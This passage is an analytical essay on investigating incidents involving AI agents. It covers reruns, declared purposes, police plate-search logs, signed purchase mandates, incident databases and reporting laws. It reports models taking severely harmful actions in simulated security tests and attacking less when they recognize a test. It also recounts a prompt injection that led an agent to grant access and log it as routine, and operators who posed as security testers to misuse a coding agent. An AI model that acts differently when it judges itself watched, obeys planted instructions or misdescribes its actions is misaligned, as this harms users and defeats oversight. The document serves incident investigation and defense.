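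A different kind of awareness can have the opposite effect. A model that correctly concludes that nothing in a simulation is real may attack there but refrain in the real world. In Anthropic's version of the security exercise, Opus 5 took a severely harmful action in 31% of runs and Mythos 5.1 in 33%, compared with 82% for Mythos 5. The two newer models did so only after expressing the correct belief that the environment was simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about applying those rates to real systems.

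The best evidence that training reduced attacks is the comparison of the two versions of Mythos 5, because they started from the same point. But the extra exercises may also have taught the model to recognize tests of its limits. AISI's argument is inconclusive too, because test recognition rising as attacks fell doesn't prove that one caused the other. Training and test recognition probably both contribute. A good next experiment would be to edit the clues that reveal a test and see whether the newer models' attack rates rise.

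Newer models from other companies have not necessarily improved. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) found that this OpenAI model attacked more often than its predecessors. But in 89% of runs the model wrote in its reasoning that its tool results were fabricated, so its attack rate is hard to interpret. AISI recommends treating such behaviour as important evidence even when a model describes its situation as a simulation, because Mythos 5 also described real people as simulated.

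Mythos 5.1's rate also varied greatly with the set-up, from 33% in one simulation to 0.3% in the other. Anthropic counted any severely harmful action, including faking an identity, while AISI counted only attempts to deliver malicious code. The scenarios also differed, and Anthropic's automated tester was trying to provoke bad behaviour. Neither figure measures how likely the model is to attack somebody in ordinary use.

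### From a tendency to a single incident

Reruns show what a model tends to do from a given starting point. They cannot show which of the possible causes produced a single past incident, but they can sometimes put useful limits on how probable each cause is.

Suppose the company in the customer export example suspects that an email contained a prompt injection. It restores everything the agent had read and restarts it 100 times, and the agent exports the whole table in 80 runs. When the company replaces the suspicious email with a harmless one, the agent exports the whole table in 20 of 100 runs. At most 20 of the original 80 exports would therefore have happened without the suspicious email, so at least 60 depended on it. If the reruns match the original conditions and the measured rates are accurate, the probability that the actual export depended on the email is at least 60 out of 80,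 or 75%.

That would be strong evidence for an injection, but it leaves up to a 25% chance that the agent would have exported the table anyway. If the rate stayed near 80% after the swap, the company should look for a different cause. If the agent almost never exported the table in any rerun, the original export might have been a rare event, or the company might have failed to restore something that affected it, such as an entry in the agent's memory.

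Changing the request can test other explanations. Suppose the manager typed "get me the customer figures for spring", which could mean totals or names. The company could rerun the agent with a request for sales totals only.

| Change | If a hidden instruction caused the export | If the vague request caused it | If the agent tends to take too much |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace the suspicious email | Exports mostly stop | Exports continue | Exports continue |
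| Ask clearly for totals only | Exports continue | Exports mostly stop | Exports continue |

The causes may also combine, for example if the agent obeys the email only when the request is vague. Changing either one would then stop the export. The company should run all four combinations of original and edited email with original and edited request. It should start each run before the agent reads the email, because any later text may already be affected by it. The edited email should be about as long and as ordinary as the original, so that the hidden instruction is the main difference.

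None of these experiments can show why the manager wanted the list. The manager's purpose can affect the agent only through the text it receives. If a thief and an honest manager type the same sentence, then for any output

P(output | text, theft) = P(output | text, mailing)

Rerunning the agent on the saved prompt doesn't help the company tell theft from legitimate use, because the likelihood ratio is still one after any number of runs. If the thief worded the request differently, the difference is already in the saved prompt. The company could ask the agent why the manager wanted the customer list, but every answer would be a guess based on that same prompt.

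## Checking the action against a purpose declared beforehand

Rerunning the agent can't reveal why the manager wanted the customer list, but the company could have asked in advance. A purpose declaration states what an action is for and is recorded before the action happens. For example, the agent might refuse to export the table until the manager entered a purpose such as "spring mailing, campaign 118", which the company would store with the export.

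A purpose declared beforehand is better evidence than an explanation given afterwards. Three weeks later, the manager knows that the list is on sale and may know what the investigators have found, so a guilty manager can choose an innocent story that fits. A declaration commits the manager to a story before they know which facts anyone will check.

Late explanations can also be hard to disprove. *How rogue officers turned a nationwide camera network into a tool* (2026), a Washington Post investigation published in The Philadelphia Inquirer, reports that a county sheriff in Idaho repeatedly looked up his wife's car in a database of licence-plate sightings. He later argued he had been checking the system's reliability, and the state's attorney general decided his office couldn't prove a crime. If the sheriff had been required to enter that reason before each search, somebody could have asked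 at the time why the test needed his wife's car.

But a declaration that nobody checks is very weak evidence. A manager who wants to sell the list can type "spring mailing, campaign 118" as easily as one who is planning the mailing. If both would enter it, the likelihood ratio is one, and the odds of misuse stay at the 1 to 100 estimated from the export line.

### Stated reasons in police search logs

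American police forces have recorded reasons for searches on a large scale. Flock Safety sells them access to more than 120,000 roadside cameras that record passing licence plates. An officer can search the records without a warrant, and the search log has a field for the reason.

Officers often write almost nothing when recording the reason for a search. In Joplin, Missouri, an advocacy group obtained the police logs and found that 85% of searches had a one-word reason, such as "suspicious" or "drugs". Fewer than 3% had a link to a criminal case.

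A vague reason for a search protects a dishonest officer because honest officers write the same thing. IBTimes UK's *Police Surveillance Abuse Exposed as Officers Face Allegations* describes a Milwaukee officer who, prosecutors allege, searched 179 times for the plates of a woman he was dating and her former partner. He gave "investigation" as the reason every time. Internal reviewers didn't catch him. One of the victims found the searches on Have I Been Flocked, a website that publishes police search logs obtained through public records requests.

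More specific reasons don't help much if nobody compares them with the facts. Atlanta Black Star (2026) reports allegations that another officer tracked his estranged wife more than 700 times over nearly two years, giving reasons such as "Drugs/Narcotics". That entry looks better than "investigation", and it is also easier to disprove, because someone can check whether the department has a drugs case involving her car.

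In June 2025, Flock introduced a tool to block searches for forbidden purposes, but the ACLU, a civil liberties group, says officers found that they could enter "investigation" or even "hehehe" as the reason and the search would go through. Flock later replaced the open text box with a menu. It says the menu makes documentation clearer and audits more consistent, which is probably true. The ACLU objects that the menu also gives officers a list of acceptable answers, whether or not they are accurate.

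Stated reasons can be useful when officers tell the truth. EFF, a digital rights group, analysed millions of searches and found that school police in Buford, Georgia, had run more than 375 to check whether pupils lived in the district, over half of their searches between January 2025 and March 2026. The officers had no reason to hide a purpose that the school district defended, so outsiders could read it in the log and object. A declaration therefore works best against misuse by people who, unlike a thief, don't think they are doing anything wrong.

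Honest users also write bad declarations. EFF asked a North Carolina police department about a search with the stated reason "Employment Background". The chief called this a poor choice of words and said the officer was looking into a possible breach of a protective order that came up during a background check. That explanation may well be right, but it too came after the fact. A department that treated every odd entry as misconduct would accuse some innocent officers.

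### Who checks the reasons

The checks that have exposed officers mostly used facts from outside the reason field. When the police department in Mooresville, North Carolina, audited its searches, it found 31 that an officer had allegedly made to track her boyfriend's ex-wife. The department required a reason for every search, but its chief said the officer had made at least two of the 31 while off duty, according to ABC7's *NC police officer allegedly used Flock license plate cameras*. A duty roster is harder for an officer to falsify than a reason she types herself.

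Some departments can't rely on such audits because the person in charge of them is the suspect. The Philadelphia Inquirer describes a Georgia police chief who looked up his former girlfriend and her daughter about 600 times. A declaration is also tied to an account, which may not belong to the person using it. The Institute for Justice's *Police Have Reportedly Used License Plate Readers to Stalk Romantic Interests* lists an Indianapolis officer accused of using a colleague's login to track his ex-wife more than 1,000 times.

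The volume of searches is a further obstacle. Have I Been Flocked's *Flock Tells Customers to Disable Nationwide Lookup* estimates that a small town sharing its cameras nationally would have to review about 150,000 searches a week. Outsiders may now find it harder to help with this review. The site's *Flock Decides Cops Can't Be Trusted with Cop Data* quotes an officer who says that Flock removed licence plates and officers' names from the logs of searches across the network in December 2025 to protect officers and active investigations.

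The Washington Post counted at least 50 officers whom authorities had accused of or charged with misusing plate readers, a count that excludes any officer who was never caught. A Flock investor defended the system by calling the number tiny compared with the hundreds of thousands of officers in the country. Flock's chief executive argues that the logs led to the officers being caught, and the logs did help prove many of the cases.

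In August 2026, Flock announced that it would require a criminal case number for every search and automatically review all searches for abnormal activity. Only about a third of its 7,000 police agencies had been using the automatic review, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Flock unveils changes after Post report on police misuse of its network* (2026). A case number is a much better declaration than "investigation" because it refers to a file that other people wrote. An officer could still enter the number of an unrelated case, but would then have to explain how the car was connected to it. If the officer searches the same plate under different case numbers, the review tool flags it. Kantra (2026) reports that a Georgia sheriff credited the tool with exposing three deputies.

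Nobody has published how many misusers the tool misses or how many honest officers it flags. In the Inquirer's report, Max Isaacs of New York University's Policing Project recommends against letting the tool replace human auditors until there is evidence that it works.

### What a failed check is worth

The company in the export example could check declared purposes better than most police forces, because it has fewer exports to check and knows its own mailings. It could compare each declaration with the marketing calendar and the mailing contractor's receipts. The check would fail if campaign 118 didn't exist or didn't need the whole customer table, or if the contractor never received the list.

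Suppose also that the check fails in 60% of misuse sessions and 3% of legitimate ones. A legitimate session could fail because of a mistyped number or a mailing that marketing cancelled. The likelihood ratio for a failure is 20, so a failure raises the odds of misuse from 1:100 to 20:100, a probability of about 17%.

Those figures assume that misusers don't prepare. A thief who knows about the check can look up a real campaign on the calendar and time the export to match. If such preparation cuts misusers' failure rate to 6%, the ratio falls to 2 and a failure raises the probability of misuse to only about 2%. The table applies both rates to the 2,020 sessions with a full export, of which 20 were misuse.

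| | Misuse sessions that fail | Legitimate sessions that fail | Chance that a failed session is misuse | Chance that a passed session is misuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misusers don't prepare | 12 | 60 | 17% | 0.4% |
| Misusers prepare | 1.2 on average | 60 | 2% | 1% |

Even in the better case, 60 of the 72 failures are honest, so a failure justifies a conversation with the manager but not a dismissal. Reducing honest failures matters as much as catching more thieves. If only 0.6% of legitimate sessions failed, there would be 12 honest failures and 12 dishonest ones, so a failure would indicate a 50% chance of theft. The company could get closer to that rate by letting staff choose a campaign from a menu instead of typing a number. But thieves could also pick a valid campaign from the menu, much as officers could pick a valid reason from Flock's.

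A better way to stop misusers from preparing is to check something they don't control. The agent could message the head of the campaign before the export and ask for confirmation. A thief would then need an accomplice or a campaign head who approves messages without reading them. This is stricter than searching afterwards for any suitable mailing, as in the hospital audits, because the manager has to name one and its head has to agree. (The two checks overlap, so an investigator shouldn't multiply their likelihood ratios as if they were independent.)

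Penalties for lying also help, particularly if a false declaration is itself an offence. The company might be unable to prove that the manager sold the list but easily able to prove that campaign 118 never existed. However, if the company punishes false statements but accepts vague ones, staff will learn to write things like "business purposes", which nobody can prove was a lie. The form should therefore require a claim specific enough to be proved false.

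### Limits that the software enforces

A declared purpose is more useful if it limits what the user can do next. Database designers call one version of this purpose-based access control. The owner labels each kind of data with the purposes it may serve, and anyone running a query must declare a purpose. A query for a mailing could read names and email addresses but not payment histories. The database still can't verify that the mailing is real, but someone who lies about the purpose gets only the data allowed for the purpose they declared.

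Sinha and Zaharia, in *Permission isn't purpose*, apply the idea to AI agents with Omnigent, an open-source tool that checks each tool call against the session's declared purpose. In their example, a user asks an agent to run a data quality check on a customer table and post a summary to a dashboard. One field holds a prompt injection, disguised as a system note, with a request to give an outside auditor access. The agent has permission to grant access because it needs to do so in other jobs.

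Without a declared purpose, the agent granted the access and logged it as routine audit activity. When a purpose was declared, the software let the agent read the table, asked a person to approve the dashboard post, and blocked the agent from granting access. This was a single demonstration by people promoting the tool, so it doesn't show how often the method would stop an attack or block honest work.

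Such a limit mainly helps an investigator distinguish the user's plans from the agent's mistakes. If the manager had declared "spring sales totals only" and the agent then tried to export every customer's details, an injection or an overreaching agent would be a more likely cause than theft, because a thief would have had to declare something broad enough to allow the export. But if the manager had declared a full export for the mailing, the software would have allowed it whether the manager was honest or a thief. Sinha and Zaharia acknowledge that a declared intent controls which actions run, "not what flows through the allowed ones".

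### The user's declaration and the agent's plan

An agent's statement of its plan is not a declaration, although the two are easily confused because both come before the action. Any purpose the agent gives may be its guess, as in a reasoning trace. A hidden instruction can also change what the agent writes, so its stated plan may match the harmful action. In Omnigent's demonstration, the agent repeated the attacker's story when it described the access grant as audit activity.

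Omnigent therefore lets the agent draft the purpose but requires a person to approve it, and the agent can't widen it afterwards. Approval formally makes the statement the user's own, but if the manager clicked "approve" without reading it, it is weak evidence of what the manager wanted, and a sentence in the manager's own words would be better.

According to Lasso Security, the action checker in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the agent's reasoning or tool results, so the agent's justifications can't influence whether an action is approved. Similarly, when Anthropic's monitor had no access to Mythos 5's reasoning trace, it flagged more of the model's actions.

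The agent's plan still helps show where an error began. Suppose the manager declared a mailing to one region. If the agent planned to export only that region but exported everything, the error probably occurred while it carried out the plan. If it planned a full export from the start, it probably misread the request or took the plan from another source.

### Operators who claimed to be security testers

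Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes the best-known case of people giving an AI a false purpose. A group that Anthropic believes is sponsored by the Chinese state used Claude Code against about 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies, and broke into a handful of them. The operators gave Claude a specific purpose, saying that they worked for legitimate cybersecurity firms and were doing defensive testing.

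Little in any single request contradicted the group's story. Its software divided each attack into small technical tasks that looked legitimate on their own, and it relied mostly on standard open-source tools for security testing. Claude did 80% to 90% of the work without human direction. Anthropic says that it eventually detected the group because the activity was sustained, but that the story had worked long enough for the group to launch its campaign.

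The claim was easy to check outside the conversation. A genuine tester has permission from the organisation whose systems are being tested, and any of the targets could have said that it had given none. Within the conversation, Claude had only the operators' word. The operators also risked little by lying, since Anthropic's immediate sanction was to ban their accounts, and a well-funded group can probably get new ones.

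Some AI developers now offer verified access for security work. Applicants establish who they are and what work they do, and the developer then relaxes some of the safeguards that would otherwise block them. This could help defenders such as the staff at Hugging Face, whose log analysis the providers' safeguards blocked. It also makes lying riskier, because a verified user who is caught could lose their reputation and perhaps their job.

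Verification usually establishes a person's identity and occupation, but whether they are misusing the agent depends on what they are doing that day. A qualified tester can attack a company that never hired them, and a thief can steal a verified account. To catch either, the developer would need a list of the systems the client has agreed to have tested, and until when. Software could easily compare the agent's targets with that list, but getting clients to confirm it would be harder, partly because companies may not want an AI developer to know when they are testing their defences.

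### Signed mandates for purchases

Payment companies have gone furthest in turning a user's wishes into something that software can check. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* sets out a system, originally from Google, for purchases by AI agents. Its central record is a mandate, a statement of what the agent may buy and pay, with a digital signature that anyone can check. If the user is present, they see the final order and sign it. If the agent is to buy something later, such as concert tickets when they go on sale, the process is longer:

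1. The agent turns the user's request into limits, such as a maximum price.
2. The user reviews and signs the limits on a trusted screen, which must not rely on a language model. The signed limits also identify the agent's own signing key.
3. The agent finds the goods, and the merchant signs the details of the order.
4. The agent signs the order and sends it to the merchant with the user's signed limits.
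5. The merchant's software checks the signatures, confirms that nobody has altered the order, and tests it against each relevant limit. The companies handling the payment make similar checks.

Under the protocol, approved agent providers can also sign mandates, but the merchant then has to trust the provider's word that the user agreed.

The card networks have similar systems. Mastercard's *Verifiable Intent (VI)* (2026), designed to work with AP2, gives the example of a user who asks for a racket and balls for under $300 from a named shop. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol has the merchant check a signature to confirm that the request comes from a trusted agent and is unaltered. Google and Mastercard have given their designs to the FIDO Alliance, an industry standards body, for further development.

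These records help much more with some disputes than with others. The table draws on an earlier version of AP2, which listed the evidence for common disputes, and on an analysis by the law firm FBT Gibbons.

| Dispute | What the mandate can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The buyer denies making the purchase | The buyer's key signed the order or the limits | Whether a thief controlled the account |
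| The agent chose blue shoes instead of red, and the buyer approved them | The buyer signed an order for blue shoes | Whether the buyer read it carefully |
| The agent exceeded the buyer's budget | The order broke a signed limit | Who bears the loss |
| The agent kept to the limits but bought something the buyer didn't want | The order met the signed limits | Whether the buyer can still get a refund |
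| The goods never arrived | The merchant accepted the order | Whether the merchant shipped them |

Mandates are strongest against first-party fraud. A signature on the order is more direct evidence than the purchase history that Visa's older rule relies on, and it works for a first-time customer.

These checks are weakest when the agent stays within the limits but doesn't do what the user wanted. Mastercard's system enforces the amount, payee and merchant, but treats the product's name, brand, colour and size as background information. An agent that bought the wrong racket from the right shop for $250 could therefore pass every automatic check. FBT Gibbons gives the example of an agent that buys the wrong replacement filter at double the price. The purchase may count as authorised under the US rules on electronic transfers because the consumer gave the agent access, which would leave the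 consumer without the usual protection.

Neither AP2 nor Mastercard's specification includes a procedure for resolving disputes. According to Chargeflow's *AI Agent Chargeback Liability* (2026), Visa's rules of October 2026 make the cardholder responsible for what a registered agent provider does but don't include a separate procedure for disputes over agents' purchases. (Chargeflow sells software for contesting such disputes.) A mandate can therefore give the bank a much clearer record of what the buyer agreed to while still leaving the bank to decide who pays.

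The company could apply this idea to its customer table. The manager would sign a mandate for one export, for campaign 118, to the mailing contractor's server, valid until six that evening. The agent would refuse any other destination. A manager who wanted to sell the list would then have to get it out another way, and the attempt would break the mandate or leave a record outside the agent's log. But the mandate would not expose a manager who sold the list through a friend at the contractor, because that export would go to the approved server, for a real campaign, before six o'clock.

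## Reporting cases whose cause stays unknown

If the manager sold the list through a friend at the contractor, the company may end its investigation having found a valid mandate and a real campaign, with several explanations it can't rule out. It has to report this in a form that other people can use. The board will want to know whether to discipline the manager, and anyone who later adds the case to a database will probably have to reduce it to a word or two.

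### Writing the finding

"We could not establish the cause" may be true, but it doesn't tell the reader what the investigators learned. A more useful finding states which explanations the evidence excludes, which it leaves open, and what record would decide between them. For the customer export, it might read:

> The agent exported 48,000 customer records at 14:07 on 10 March, after someone typed a request for the full table in the manager's account. The agent did not exceed its instructions. We have everything the agent read, including its memory, and found no hidden instruction, so we rule out prompt injection. We cannot tell whether the manager wanted the list for campaign 118 or wanted to sell it, whether someone else was using the account, or whether the list leaked later by accident. The contractor's download log would show whether anyone there copied the file. We asked for it on 2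 April and have not received it.

Investigators are justified in saying they have excluded an explanation only if the records would have shown it had it been true. Finding no hidden instruction in a copy of what the agent read is good evidence against an injection if the copy is complete, but not if it lacks two emails. Yun and colleagues recommend separate labels for a search that found nothing, a field that the agent left blank, and evidence that the investigator never received, all of which are easily summarized as "nothing found".

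They also recommend noting which version of the evidence each finding rests on, since a later file can support a conclusion that was previously only a guess. Each finding should therefore include a date and a list of the records it relies on.

The report should also explain why a question is still open. The contractor's log may still exist, so that question may yet be answered. The agent's logs could not reveal the manager's purpose even if the company had kept every one, because an honest manager and a thief would have left the same entries. A reader who sees only "unresolved" might wait for more logs when the only useful evidence would be a message to a buyer or an unexplained payment.

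A report should give innocent explanations the same prominence as explanations that involve misuse. "Misuse cannot be excluded" sounds like an accusation, but in the invented company it would be true of nearly all the 2,020 sessions with a full export.

### How incident collections code intent

The AI Incident Database is the best-known public collection of harms and near-harms involving AI, and is meant to help others avoid repeating them. Its editors rely mostly on news reports, legal allegations and company disclosures. In *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024) describe the difficulties they and other editors face. The database defines an incident as an "alleged" harm or near-harm, so an editor can add a case without deciding whether the allegation is true.

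Paeth and colleagues distinguish facts that are unavailable from facts that are unattainable. A fact is unavailable if, for example, a company knows which model it was running but doesn't tell the public. The model's input may be unattainable if the logs never captured it or someone destroyed them. Compulsory reporting would help only with unavailable facts.

They also class causation as unattainable, because it depends on what would have happened if the AI system had behaved differently. That is too pessimistic for some agents. A company with complete records can estimate what would have happened by rerunning the agent, although an editor working from a newspaper article can't.

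The database hosts several classification schemes, which treat uncertainty differently. The Goals, Methods, and Failures taxonomy covers the technical causes of failure, and editors had applied it to 188 incidents by 2024. Its annotators mark each label "known" or "potential", quote the passage they relied on and give their reasons. This is a good way to record uncertain causes, but the taxonomy doesn't suit cases in which a person misused technology that worked as designed.

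Another scheme, from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, covers harm. Its developers rewrote definitions and examples several times to make annotators agree more often. Paeth and colleagues report, without giving a figure, that this reduced disagreement but did not remove it, partly because annotators had different cultural and personal experiences. CSET's later *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, which examines more than 200 incidents, identifies six mechanisms and divides them into intentional and unintentional harm.

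A third scheme, from the MIT AI Risk Repository, has a field for intent. Under this scheme, the AI Incident Database lists 560 incidents as unintentional, 416 as intentional and 12 (1.2%) as "other". "Other" is the only option when the intent is unknown, and it also covers cases that could be both intentional and unintentional.

The scheme classifies a harm as intentional if it was an expected outcome of pursuing a goal, but doesn't specify whose goal. If a hidden instruction in an email had caused the customer export, the attacker would have expected the leak, but the manager would not. "Intentional" also doesn't mean malicious. The same page lists only 283 incidents under malicious actors and misuse, so at least 133 of the 416 intentional incidents belong to other categories, such as discrimination or misinformation.

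### Labels from a language model

A language model, rather than people, assigned these intent labels. *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) describes a tool that sends the reports on each incident to the model, which summarises them and chooses the categories. The tool also stores a short justification for each choice and a confidence rating for the analysis, based on whether the reports contained enough information. Researchers could use that rating to set aside doubtful cases, but the totals don't show it.

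The MIT AI Incident Tracker now applies the method to 1,600 incidents, and the MIT AI Risk Initiative says about half are intentional. It isn't clear how reliable the labels are. According to the tracker's overview, the tool agrees with an expert consensus about as well as two experts agree with each other, and an article on this is to follow. According to *How is AI harming us?*, the Initiative's main page for the project, nobody has yet completed a systematic validation study. Neither page gives a reliability figure for the intent labels. Mylius's spot-checks covered harm severity, and the tool's ratings may have differed from a person's by one or two points in roughly 20% of incidents.

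The tracker's timeline page reports that the intentional share has been rising and that systems for generating video, voices or images now account for around half of all incidents. The purpose of a faked video of a celebrity promoting an investment is obvious, so coders probably label such cases correctly. The rise may therefore mean that more incidents have an obvious purpose. It provides little information about cases like the customer export, which seldom reach a newspaper and would be hard to code if they did.

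The OECD runs a monitor that also draws on news stories. Separately, it proposes the reporting form that puts overreliance and intentional misuse in one option. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) note in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* that people filling in the form indicate whether the system was a direct cause or a contributing factor, choose from categories such as human error, and can describe failures of the data, model or system in their own words. The categories they mention do not include "unknown".

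### What forced choices do to statistics

Yun and colleagues kept their unresolved cases, so their data can show what happens when a dataset leaves such cases out. They ran agents in a simulated bank and used fixed rules about authorisation to decide whether each run contained an incident. Of the 694 completed runs, 23 contained an incident, 394 did not and 277 stayed unresolved.

Let I be the number of incidents, U the number of unresolved runs and N the total. At one extreme, none of the unresolved runs was an incident, and at the other, all of them were. The true share p must therefore satisfy

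I / N ≤ p ≤ (I + U) / N

Here the lower bound is 23 / 694, or 3.3%, and the upper bound is 300 / 694, or 43.2%. The gap between them is U / N, the share of unresolved runs. Only better records or clearer rules would narrow it. Unlike an opinion poll's margin of error, the gap would not shrink with ten times as many runs if the same proportion stayed unresolved.

The incident rate among the 417 resolved runs is 5.5% (23 incidents). Applying that rate to all 694 runs assumes that incidents are as common among the 277 unresolved runs, which would mean about 15 more. If half the unresolved runs were incidents, the overall rate would be 23%.

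The assumption that unresolved cases resemble resolved ones is especially doubtful in misuse investigations. Investigators can quickly resolve cases in which misuse left an obvious clue, so the remaining cases include those in which it looked like ordinary work. They also include honest sessions with poor records. Misuse could be more or less common among them than among the resolved cases, but there is no reason to expect the same rate.

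Dropping cases can also create an apparent effect. In 262 of the runs, no attacker's text reached the agent, either because the researchers had planned no attack or because there was no opportunity to carry out the planned one. They planned to add hidden instructions in 432 runs and delivered them in 378.

| | Incidents | Non-incidents | Unresolved | Share if unresolved runs are dropped | Possible share |
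|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack delivered | 5 | 141 | 116 | 3.4% | 1.9% to 46.2% |
| Attack planned, usually delivered | 18 | 253 | 161 | 6.6% | 4.2% to 41.4% |

Attacks seem to double the incident rate if the unresolved runs are dropped. When those runs are included, the possible incident rates with and without attacks overlap so much that incidents could even have been rarer in the runs with attacks. Yun and colleagues don't claim an effect. Of the 48 runs with no planned attack, 21 were also unresolved, so attackers didn't create most of the doubt.

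If the 12 "other" cases were the only unknown ones, the same formula would put the intentional share in the AI Incident Database between 42.1% and 43.3%. That range looks far too narrow. Researchers with complete logs of a simulated bank couldn't resolve 40% of their runs, while a language model reading news stories left about 1% of incidents without a definite intent. Deciding whether a celebrity video is a scam is much easier than deciding whether a payment was authorised, so the database should have fewer unknowns, but probably not that few. If 20% of its cases were unknown, the range would be 20 points wide.

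A later investigator may use these totals from a public database to estimate a base rate for misuse, even though some of the "intentional" labels were guesses about cases much like the one under investigation. Those guesses would then count as prior evidence against the next suspect.

The people who run a collection can avoid this by publishing a separate count of unresolved cases. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) do something similar for trends in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*. They estimate whether a type of harm is growing faster than people's exposure to it, and label it "Unclassifiable" when the data can't support an answer. If experts' plausible estimates differ by a factor of more than 100, the analyst abstains. Mengesha and colleagues call this "a valid finding in its own right" because it shows a regulator where the data are too poor to act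 on.

### What the law asks about cause

Mandatory reports could give investigators better information than news stories do, but the main laws on AI incidents cover few cases, and the American ones require almost no information about cause.

| Law | Position in December 2026 | Deadline | Questions about cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Duties start in stages | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 otherwise | What went wrong and the likely cause, with root causes in a final report |
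| California's SB 53 | In force | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | None specifically |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | 72 hours, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | None specifically |

The EU Act applies to "serious" incidents, such as deaths, serious damage to property and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. Its duties start in stages, so a company has to check which ones already apply to its type of system. Sidhu and colleagues explain that the European Commission treats reporting as a process in which a company can give a likely cause first and a definite one later. This suits investigations in which evidence arrives slowly. But a company that has to name a "likely cause" within days may enter a guess that readers later mistake for a finding. The form would be safer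 if it also had a field for other explanations that remained open.

Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must separately report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. The third draft of a code of practice on how to comply asked for the "chain of events" and a "root cause analysis", but Ezell and colleagues pointed out in 2025 that the EU had not explained how to do such an analysis or what information to base it on. A developer with full reasoning traces and one with only a database log could both submit something labelled a root cause analysis.

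California's form has four items, according to the text of the law published by Counsel Stack: the date, the reasons the event qualifies as a critical safety incident, a "short and plain statement" describing it, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of a model. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* describes an online portal where developers and members of the public can file reports. New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has the same four items. A developer could explain the cause in the short statement, but neither law requires this.

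Under both laws, a developer who learns more after the first report "may" amend it. New York's deadline starts when the developer has good reason to believe an incident has occurred, so the first report will often come before anyone knows the cause. If the developer never amends it, the state may be left with the account written on the third day. The RAISE Act lets large developers argue that another person or factor was responsible, but doesn't require them to do so in the report, where an investigator could check the argument while the records still exist.

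Few incidents qualify as critical safety incidents in either state. These generally involve death or injury, or harm from a catastrophic risk. New York defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The definition of a critical safety incident also covers a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring, but only outside tests designed to provoke this and only if it materially raises catastrophic risk. Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that California's law did not cover the OpenAI attack. The export of 48,000 customer records would not qualify either.

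California may go further. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) announced next steps in November on mandatory safety standards and oversight. New York adopted California's definition of a critical safety incident, and in *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) expect California's implementation of its law to influence AI governance around the world.

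### Confidential detail and public accountability

California and New York both exempt the reports from public-records requests. California will publish anonymised totals each year from January 2027, and New York from January 2028. Mengesha and colleagues note that no one in the EU is required to combine or publish such reports.

There are good reasons for secrecy. Publishing a user's prompts, the emails an agent read or its reasoning trace could expose customers a second time, or show attackers which hidden instruction worked. Removing names may not be enough. Sidhu and colleagues cite research in which attackers recovered sensitive information from data that organisations had tried to anonymise. A company that expects publication may also write as little as the law allows, and the "short and plain statement" lets it leave out a lot.

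Confidentiality can also encourage people to come forward. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of cloud services for generative AI in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. A manager who had shared a customer list by mistake would be more likely to report it if the report couldn't lead directly to dismissal. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), which draws on nine case studies from safety-critical industries, treats reporter anonymity and the enforcement of reporting as separate design choices. A regulator could therefore compel companies to report while protecting employees who report voluntarily.

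The best argument for publication is that companies can misread their own incidents. In September, Anthropic withdrew its July account of its models' break-ins after outside critics, working only from the public post, had questioned it. The criticism may not have caused the withdrawal, but if Anthropic had sent the account only to a confidential office, no outsider could have questioned it. Yet the critics couldn't have done the September analysis, because it depended on full transcripts and access to the models.

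A reporting system can provide for both. The regulator or an independent investigator would receive the prompts, traces and logs in confidence. The public would get a short finding that lists the explanations ruled out, those still open and the missing record, without naming anyone whose guilt is unproven. Companies would have to update the finding when the evidence changed, and the annual totals would include the number of unresolved cases. In the customer export case, outsiders could ask why the contractor had never handed over its download log, without seeing the customers' details or learning the manager's name.

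## Deciding what to record before an incident

The contractor's download log might have settled one of the open questions about the customer export, but after the leak the company could only ask for it. If the contract had entitled the company to a copy, it would already have had the log. Many gaps in an investigation are easy to prevent but often impossible to fill afterwards, so it makes sense to decide before an incident which explanations an investigator will need to tell apart.

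Zhao (2026) suggests in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* that, before anyone reads a log, a claim about an agent should specify the policy, the actions and period it covers, the records that would settle it and who writes them, and the rule for reaching a verdict. Somebody could check the claim "In March, the agent exported the full customer table only with an approval that named the destination", but not the claim "Our agent is safe".

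### Which records separate which explanations

The table shows how the same reasoning applies to the export. "Saved model state" means the exact model version, its settings and memory, and the text in its context window, all of which are needed for a rerun.

| Record | Explanations it can help separate | Who could forge it | Cost in storage and privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full inputs | A hidden instruction, or an order typed in the manager's account | Whoever controls the agent's software | Large; holds private emails and customer data |
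| Links between actions and sources | A destination that came from an email, or from the user | The agent, if it writes the links itself | Small; adds little to the inputs |
| Reasoning trace | An agent that exceeded its instructions, or one that followed them | The model, which can omit or invent reasons | Medium; may repeat anything the agent read |
| Declared purpose | Overreach by the agent, or a planned full export; theft or a mailing only if somebody checks | The user | Tiny; reveals staff's plans |
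| Approvals | An export that a second person accepted, or one the manager ordered alone | Anyone using the approver's account, or the agent if it logs its own approvals | Tiny; identifies staff |
| Delegation of authority | The manager's task, or another user's | Whoever controls the login system | Small; shows who did what for whom |
| Saved model state | A hidden instruction, or the agent's own habits | The provider, by supplying a different version | Large if it includes the weights; otherwise much like the inputs |

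Recording sessions is a bigger problem for privacy than for storage, which is rarely an obstacle. If a session averages a megabyte of text, 100,000 sessions a year take up 100 gigabytes, which fits on a laptop.

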